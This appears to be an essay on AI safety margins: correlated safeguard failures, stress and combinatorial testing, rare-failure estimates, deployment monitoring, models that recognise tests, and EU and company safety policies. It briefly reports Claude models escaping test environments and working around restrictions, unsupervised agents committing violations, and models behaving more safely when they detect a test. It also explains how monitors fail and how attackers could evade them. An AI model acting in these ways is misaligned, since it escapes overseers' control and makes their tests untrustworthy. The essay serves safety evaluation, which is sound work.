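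If two filters in a stack learned from the same public datasets, their measured miss rates are probably both too low for new kinds of attack, and the filters may well miss the same new kinds. Multiplying the two rates to estimate how often both fail then repeats the error in the three-layer example.

### Two shifts on one probe

Most tests of monitors change one condition at a time. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) also changed two at once in *Legible Failures*, using a probe they trained once and then froze. The probe detects reasoning errors, not misuse. Each prompt pairs several nouns with actions, adds filler and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. The probe reads the correct pairing from the model's activations, and if the model's answer differs, that suggests the answer is wrong.

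The researchers compared how well the probe and the model's own confidence detected wrong answers in six open models. The probe did better on all six when they changed only the vocabulary, only the style of the filler or only its amount. When they changed the style together with either the vocabulary or the amount of filler, the probe did better on five of the six.

The exception, OLMoE-1B-7B, looks like strong amplification. The probe beat the model's own confidence by 1.8 ROC-AUC points with no shift and by 3.2 to 8.5 points under each single shift, so no single test showed a problem. Adding the separate effects predicts advantages of 5.3 and 9.9 points for the two combinations, but the probe did worse than the model's confidence by 8.1 and 14.9 points.

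The other five models don't show the same pattern. In eight of their ten combined tests, the advantage was larger than the additive prediction. OLMoE also had by far the smallest advantage before any shift, so its probe had little margin to lose. Its result is a good reason to test a monitor under combined shifts, but it isn't evidence that two shifts usually reduce a probe's advantage by more than the sum of their separate effects.

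### Different kinds of check

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different kinds of check, examine different inputs or learn from different data. The best evidence concerns the kind of check. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that approve or block an agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

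| Pair of safeguards | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

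By this measure, the two judges together count as 1.32 layers, and the rules combined with one judge count as 2.06. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges gave between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The same three judges from one company together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding a fourth judge from another company stopped 13 of these, while adding the original rules instead stopped 28.

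In these counts, an action that a judge refers to a human does not count as stopped. If every referral counts as a success, the fourth judge and the rules catch almost the same number of the 26 missed actions, 21 and 22 respectively. The value of another judge can therefore depend on whether a person is available to review its doubtful cases.

Independent safeguards are not much use if each one misses many risky actions. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they were not designed for, mostly involving cloud services and software infrastructure. They did worse on another team's collection of 558 risky commands, missing 431, while the judges missed between 336 and 407. On those commands, the misses of the paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Combining different kinds of check protected the stack less when every layer missed many of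 the commands, much as in the example with unfamiliar inputs.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on the main set, but had too little data to show that they were independent. The study also didn't include attackers who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could look for actions that both kinds of check miss, so an estimate of about two layers doesn't apply to a deliberate attack.

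### Different inputs and training data

A text filter, a probe and a permission can each respond to different information about the same request. In Fomin's comparison, the text filter Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect prompt injections. The probe caught 69.7% of the openly harmful requests and 66.7% of the injections, but raised more false alarms. The two should complement each other, although rates for whole categories don't show how often both miss the same prompt.

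A probe and trained refusal both depend on the model's activations. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower harm scores, so a probe that applied a fixed threshold to such a score would probably weaken along with refusal. A probe calibrated for each language might keep working after refusal had failed.

Permissions are the most promising layer for avoiding shared failures. A payment limit works the same way whether the request is in English or Igbo, and whether the conversation is short or long. Yang's rules, by contrast, look for patterns in text and can miss an unfamiliar form of the same action. Yang didn't test permissions, so the case for them rests on how they work, not on measured joint failures. Permissions also can't prevent harm that comes from a sequence of permitted actions when each action is harmless by itself.

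Giving safeguards different information shouldn't deprive any of them of information they need. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) presents a system whose final check compares an answer with evidence retrieved earlier. Withholding that evidence reduced the accuracy of the check's decisions from 96.0% to 69.5%.

There is less evidence for separate training data. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so buying a monitor from another company may not remove the common cause of failure. Yang's results with judges from different companies support that warning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. If that continues, each extra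 layer in a stack of language models could add less protection, even as every layer becomes more accurate.

Safeguards can also fail together when one relies on another. When Claude requested production secrets in the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, it relied on the access controls to block improper access. A gap in those controls would have exposed the secrets, even though nothing had weakened both Claude's judgment and the controls at once.

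## How to find the point at which safety fails

Before release, testers can look for a system's failure point by raising one stress until the model fails, by combining stresses, and by estimating the rate of failures too rare to turn up in a test. After release, they can watch for a rise in the failure rate.

### Raising one stress in steps

Take a stress that comes in degrees, such as the length of the context, and run the same harmful requests at each level. Then fit an S-shaped curve to the failure rates:

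failure rate at level x = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

Here c is the stress level at which half the requests fail, and k is the steepness. This is the hidden-margin model again, with a margin of k(c − x), so each step of stress reduces the margin by k.

The steepness, k, matters as much as the failure level, c. Suppose two models both fail on half the requests at stress level 6, but k is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The failure rate reaches 1% at c − 4.6/k, which is level 1.4 for the first model and level 4.5 for the second. A developer who wanted to stay below 1% could use the second model under much more stress.

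Low failure rates matter most for a release, and they are the hardest to estimate from the curve. If the true rate at some stress level is 1%, a test of 100 requests will show no failures about a third of the time. The estimate of where failures reach 1% then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so it makes sense to run more requests at mild stress levels than at severe ones.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 school maths problems, raising several kinds of stress through five levels. Golsefid defined a model's collapse point as the lowest stress level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems.

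| Kind of stress | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Changed formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Extra text on the topic | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

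The level at which a model collapsed depended on the kind of stress, and so did the ranking of the models. GPT-4o mini was more accurate than Phi-4-mini on the unaltered problems, but it collapsed under irrelevant sentences and extra text, which Phi-4-mini withstood. These levels are for maths accuracy, not safety. The last row is the closest to a safety test. Its added instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command, and all four models collapsed.

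The word "collapse" can overstate what happened. GPT-4o mini's threshold was about 71%, and its score with irrelevant sentences was 68%, averaged over all levels with heavier changes weighted more. The loss was moderate and began at the first level, which a fitted curve would have shown but a single collapse point does not.

### Real and apparent thresholds

A threshold failure is a sharp loss of safe behaviour over a small increase in stress. Golsefid's overall averages seem to show one. Accuracy held up fairly well through level 4, but by level 5 it had fallen from 98% to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini.

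Much of that drop comes from a change in the questions. The study also included unanswerable problems, which a model should flag instead of solving, and the five "levels" of these problems were five different types. Level 1 problems lacked a necessary fact, and the models flagged 92% to 95% of them. Level 5 problems contained an impossible premise, and three of the four models flagged only 7% to 8% of them. So the averages don't show that the fifth level of stress did far more harm than the fourth.

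Coarse steps can also make a gradual decline in safety look sudden. If the model with c = 6 and k = 1 is tested only at levels 0, 4 and 8, it fails on 0.2%, 12% and 88% of requests, which looks like a collapse after level 4. At levels 5, 6 and 7 the rates are 27%, 50% and 73%, so safety declines gradually. To find out whether a threshold is real, a tester can add levels around the drop. If the whole drop still happens within one step, however small the steps become, the threshold is probably real.

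Pass/fail scoring has a similar effect. If a model's logit gap on one request falls from 6 to 4, 2 and then −1, the recorded answers might be three refusals followed by compliance. The last step looks decisive, even though most of the margin was already gone.

In long tasks, one failure can spoil the whole run. Suppose an agent has 20 chances to break a rule, and stress gradually lowers its chance of keeping the rule each time:

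| Rule kept at each step | Runs with no violation |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 90% | 12% |

If a single violation is a disaster, the right-hand column is the one that matters, and the cliff is real for the user. The left-hand column is still more useful for predicting the cliff.

Averages can also hide thresholds. If each request has a sharp threshold at a different level, the average over all requests declines smoothly. A tester should therefore keep the results for each request, not only the rate at each level.

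### Testing combinations

Ten stresses at three levels each make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which is too many to test properly when each one needs many requests.

Software testers have the same problem and often use a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels at least once. NIST gives an example with four factors, each on or off. There are 16 combinations, but five tests are enough. With stresses in place of NIST's software settings, they would look like this:

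| Test | Unfamiliar language | Tools | Long context | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest covering array for ten factors with three levels each has 14 tests.

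The method depends on most failures needing only one or two factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises software studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors triggered most faults, progressively fewer faults needed three or more, and nearly all needed six or fewer. However, LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports earlier estimates that pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults. For strong assurance, NIST recommends covering every combination of four to six factors.

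Ten stresses with three levels each give 3,240 combinations of three stresses at particular levels. Each test covers 120 of these, so 14 tests can cover at most 1,680, or just over half. In the five-test example, no test applies all four stresses, and none applies just one. If test 3 fails, the tester has to remove its stresses one at a time to find out which mattered.

Unlike most software, a language model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so each row of the array needs many runs. Even 14 tests take 1,400 requests at 100 requests each.

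*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how covering arrays perform with AI models. It asked models questions about pictures and damaged the picture (such as with blur), the question (such as with typing errors), or both. The picture and the question could each be damaged in five ways at four strengths, which gave 40 single-stress tests and 400 combinations per question. Again, this tests accuracy, not safety.

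Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 single-stress tests, 29% and 26% failed under at least one combination of stresses, although only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the individual combined tests failed. The failures were concentrated in these questions, which failed on six or seven of their 400 combinations on average. If every combined test had the same 0.5% chance of failing, 87% of questions would have failed at least once.

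Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that broke other models first | 80% | 80% |

The covering array treated the kind and strength of damage on each side as four separate factors and covered every pair of their values. It could still miss a failure that needs one particular value of all four, such as strong blur with mild typing errors. The array also used some of its tests on mild damage, but testing only at maximum strength would miss failures too. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed under a milder one.

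The best method requires complete results from earlier models. Collecting these results takes a lot of resources the first time, but a developer who releases a new version every few months would soon have them.

Another approach is to predict the untested combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) ran every test with one or two stresses on five small classifiers, then trained a second model on the results to predict tests with three or four. With three stresses at five strengths each, this meant running 91 tests and predicting 125. The error in average accuracy was below 7% overall, but it reached about 11 percentage points where all three stresses were strong, which is where a tester most needs the answer. Even an accurate average would not have revealed Wan and Wang's vulnerable questions, because so few of the combined tests failed.

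### Estimating rare failures

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper bound on p = 3/n

If a model passes every trial, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations. If a model passes all 60 of its trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 5%, which would mean 50,000 failures a day for a product that receives a million such requests daily. A tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

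The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Sixty rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 60 different requests. An attacker looks for the requests most likely to work instead of drawing from the same pool as the tester.

Testers can learn more from each request by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. Some of that rise may come from errors by the judging model, as with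 the repeated sampling of Llama 2.

Sampling on this scale is expensive. With a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, 500 samples would usually contain none. Angell and colleagues therefore altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

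Testers can estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by sampling from an altered version that gives them more often, then correcting for the difference. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With this weighting, about 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's activations.

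Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, not meant to attack the model, could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise risk estimate therefore applies to only one wording, as a logit gap does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled this variation between requests with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. They first estimated the probability p that each test request would produce the unwanted output, and turned it into a score:

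score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores in many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On the line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found nothing.

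When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, though mostly for very small probabilities. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and they made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

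Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about when the worst request's probability of getting a harmful answer would exceed one half.

The forecasts also assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where the distributions differ, and they point out that real attackers adapt. The method can therefore estimate how more requests raise the risk, but not how a new language or jailbreak would raise it.

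### Watching for change in service

After release, the mix of requests changes, and the system may change too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models (2026)* lists drift in the prompts, the model, the sources it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy. A developer who can't predict all these changes can at least check whether they affect the failure rate.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard rule for this. It keeps a running total S, which rises with every violation and falls a little with every other call:

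new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + weight of the latest call)

The rule raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit. Suppose attempted violations normally make up 1% of an agent's tool calls, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 3%. Each call's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the higher rate to its probability at the normal rate. A violation therefore has a weight of ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and any other call has a weight of ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02.

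At the normal rate, the total falls by about 0.009 per call on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At a 3% rate, it rises by 0.013 per call and takes about 300 calls to reach a limit of 4, by which time the agent will have made about nine attempts. According to Reynolds and Stoumbos, this rule detects a change substantially faster than the traditional method of grouping items into batches and comparing their failure rates.

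The limit is a compromise between detection speed and false alarms. With a limit of 4, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every 8,000 calls or so, which would be several a day for a busy product. Raising the limit to 8 roughly doubles the time to detect a real change but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. The calculation assumes that calls are independent, but one persistent user who makes twenty attempts in an hour can set off the alarm even though the model hasn't changed.

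Tracking blocked attempts can reveal a change before it does any damage. Suppose permissions stop 99% of attempted violations. If attempts rise from 1% to 3% of calls, completed violations rise only from 0.01% to 0.03%. A CUSUM on completed violations would need about 30,000 calls to detect that change, and about nine violations would be completed by then. A CUSUM on attempts would need 300 calls, with an expected 0.09 completed violations.

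This works only if the software recognises and records the attempts. It would miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls, and harmful advice in plain text doesn't pass through a permission check.

Results with language models suggest that an alarm tuned for one system can't be used on another without adjustment. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning (2026)* describes CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o mini to detect drift in long dialogues. Applied unchanged to two other models, they caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues that weren't drifting. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures (2026)* likewise reports that a detector that learns what an agent's normal runs look like had to have its alarms recalibrated for every deployment.

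When only a person can judge whether a system has failed, the supply of human labels limits how quickly failures can be detected. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts (2026)* combines a small number of human labels with a larger number from another model. In a question-answering test, this method raised an alarm significantly sooner, and the improvement was greater when the labelling model was more accurate.

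### Early-warning signs

CUSUM detects a rise in failures that has already begun. In systems such as lakes and fisheries, researchers look for warning signs before a collapse. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. A ball in a shallow bowl likewise rolls further from the centre after a push than one in a deep bowl.

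Whether a similar warning appears before an AI model's safety fails is apparently still an open question, and there are reasons for doubt. The theory needs a state that persists from one moment to the next, and a chatbot that answers separate requests from different users has none, because one answer doesn't affect the next. Its pass/fail results do vary more as failures become more common, but this only reflects the higher failure rate, p, since the variance is p(1 − p), which roughly triples when p rises from 1% to 3%.

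An agent on a long task carries a state forward in its context. A tester could give it a small push, such as a colleague's suggestion to skip a check, and count how many steps the agent takes to return to following the rules. If recovery slowed as the task went on, before any violation, that would be an early-warning sign. But the warning might come too late. In the role-play attacks that Li, Zhang and colleagues studied, nearly all of the fall in the model's refusal score happened by the end of the first message.

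*SafetyDrift (2026)*, the closest existing result, uses past runs to forecast safety violations. It models an agent's run as a series of states, including a violation state that the agent cannot leave. It calculates how likely each state is to end in a violation and raises an alarm when the probability is high. The method detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. It found a sharp point of no return in some kinds of task but not in others.

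Those figures would be worse where violations are rare. Every agent in the experiments eventually committed violations when unsupervised. If only 1% of runs led to a violation and the same rates applied per run, about 13 runs would trigger an alarm for every one that needed it. *SafetyDrift* also doesn't test for growing variance or slower recovery, so it can't show whether AI agents have the signs known from other systems.

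### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But a model might recognise a test, perhaps from placeholder names or an implausible story, and behave more safely. Training may have taught it to refuse anything that resembles a test question, so this needn't involve deception.

By the rule of three, 60 trials without a failure put the upper bound on a model's failure rate at 5%. Suppose the model recognises 48 of them as tests and always behaves safely when it recognises a test. Only the other 12 then provide information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound rises to 22%. If it recognises all 60, the trials set no bound.

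In graded tests, severe stress often looks more artificial than mild stress, so the model could become more likely to recognize the test as the stress increases. That could flatten the curve, or even make the model look safer at the highest levels. Combined stresses can also look artificial. For example, real users are unlikely to send a request that is in a rare language, claims to come from an administrator, and describes an emergency with a five-minute deadline. The combination that should be most dangerous might therefore get the most careful answer, as may have happened in *Workerville*.

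Extreme-value forecasts would lose the most accuracy if the model recognised the riskiest requests, since the whole forecast depends on the ten highest scores. Extending the line to more requests can't correct for this.

Monitoring in service is less vulnerable to models that recognize tests, because it uses real requests. But a developer who sets the normal rate from tests may set it too low and get alarms soon after release. A model that could tell monitored deployments from unmonitored ones would undermine this method too.

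Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real requests from past use, with private details removed, instead of writing new ones. They can also run each request with and without the cues that make it look like a test. If the model fails more often without the cues, the difference is an estimate of how much the ordinary test overstates the model's safety margin.

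## Setting a margin and keeping it after release

A European code of practice requires the AI companies that sign it to keep a "safety margin" (the code's term) but lets them decide how wide it should be. The margin then has to last as the model gains new tools, users and abilities.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the model. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute in *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety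 margin".

The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after the assessment, which in engineering terms increases the load. Someone may circumvent or switch off a safeguard, which reduces the capacity. The measurements of both can also be wrong, for example because the tests missed some of what the model could do.

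Anthropic, which develops Claude, has reported problems with both its tests and its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the public log of its safety policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and that the company downgraded its February risk verdict.

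Suppose a developer estimates from tests that 1 in 100,000 requests involves serious misuse. The developer allows for new abilities to double that rate, for the tests to have missed half the cases, and for weakened filters to let through three times as much misuse. It should then judge the model as if the rate were 2 × 2 × 3, or 12 in 100,000. All three problems could occur together, because one new tool could make the model more capable, make the tests out of date, and open a route that a text filter doesn't cover.

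The Code sets no such numbers, and it accepts a qualitative estimate such as "moderate". But Measure 7.2 requires the developer to report details of its margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 lists grounds for updating that report, including access to additional tools, further training, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and near misses. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Access to tools belongs on the list because models refused the same harmful requests less often when they had tools. A new language or longer tasks would be grounds for an update only if they counted as a material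 change in use.

### How the Code stands in late 2026

The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

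On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained enforcement powers that let it demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

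Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that they have to decide in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard just before a release. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and proposes a public taxonomy of choices such as when to stop testing. The taxonomy would at least let outsiders see which margin a company had chosen.

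A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge a model by the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. If everyone relied on such clauses, companies could use one competitor's thin safety margin to justify their own. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July that they may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

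### Warning levels and danger levels

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer that acts only when a model reaches a threshold may act too late, so it needs a margin below the threshold.

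Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tried to quantify that margin with a "6x scaling buffer", meaning roughly that a model which passed its tests should stay below the danger level even if training were scaled up sixfold. A year later the company acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

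Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and keeps those reports. Updates between reports can cover the risks of an individual model.

Anthropic has also acted before a model reached a threshold. In early 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This commitment provides some safety margin without requiring anyone to measure how close a model is to the threshold.

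thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the rewritten policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It was presumably free to do so before, and a freedom gives outsiders less to rely on than a commitment.

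OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High capabilities require safeguards before deployment, while Critical ones require them during development. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when it has new data.

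The rules had a serious test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, so the company had gained 25 days by acting before it was certain. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework.

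Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated September 2025, with the Code. The framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds below each critical level. The gap is meant to be wide enough that a model cannot go from below the alert threshold to the critical level between two rounds of testing. If capabilities advance faster than expected, a model crosses the gap in less time.

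Capability thresholds mostly measure how much harm a model could do, not how much stress its safeguards can take. An agent may therefore lose much of its safety margin without crossing a threshold, for example when it gains both a payment tool and users who write in Igbo. The EU's Joint Research Centre proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which could detect this loss if the benchmarks included those conditions.

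### Does a factor of safety suit AI?

There is good reason to doubt that a factor of safety, the ratio of capacity to load, can work for AI, because attackers choose the load. A factor of two is generous for a beam, but it would have done little to protect the small open models in *Risk Under Pressure*. Doubling the effort needed to break them would have taken an attacker one to three more minutes per request with the slowest method.

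An aircraft's safety factor of 1.5 applies to a design that stays much the same for years, but a developer may retrain an AI model, give it tools and extend its tasks within months.

Developers also have no theory of failure from which to calculate a model's capacity. Engineers can predict a beam's strength from its material and shape, then break one to check. Anthropic had trouble with the sixfold buffer because it lacked such a theory. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A factor based on earlier models would not cover a sudden change.

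Regulators could set a maximum failure rate instead. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) recommends explicit limits on acceptable risk and cites the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without an accident, or roughly 340,000 years of flying. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and what they know about how the parts fail together. AI developers can't yet do this reliably because their safeguards often share weaknesses that nobody has measured.

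The argument in favour is that margins have long helped people who didn't fully understand what they were building. The aircraft factor rested partly on experience with successful aeroplanes, and Doorn and Hansson's defence of safety factors applies to such gaps in knowledge.

A stated margin also makes a developer's assumptions visible. "We divided the longest safe task by 1.5" is easier to check than "The risk is acceptable," because critics can see that the developer measured task length and can ask about the language, the tools and the definition of failure.

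Safety factors seem to suit stresses that have a unit of measurement and that no attacker controls, provided the developer measures them in combination. Suppose an agent's rate of attempted violations passes the developer's limit at 120,000 tokens of context when it works in English with one tool. A factor of 1.5 would cap its context at 80,000 tokens. But the agent might pass the same limit at 60,000 tokens when it has all its tools and works in the least familiar language it supports. The cap of 80,000 would then be above the failure point. Dividing the combined result by 1.5 gives a cap of 40,000.

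### Taking away tools and permissions

When a margin has become too thin, the most dependable remedy is often to remove one of the model's tools. Without its email tool, the assistant that reads hotel reviews can't leak anything to a stranger.

Anthropic has tried both monitoring and removal. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and blamed a misconfigured test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused its external cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks, then resumed them with a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks an attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

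Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent with no connection can't reach a website, whether or not a classifier recognises a bad action. The October decision isn't evidence that the classifier failed, though, because at least one of the actions dates from July. But tests without the live internet reveal less about how a model behaves with it, so the developer should allow more room for error in the assessment.

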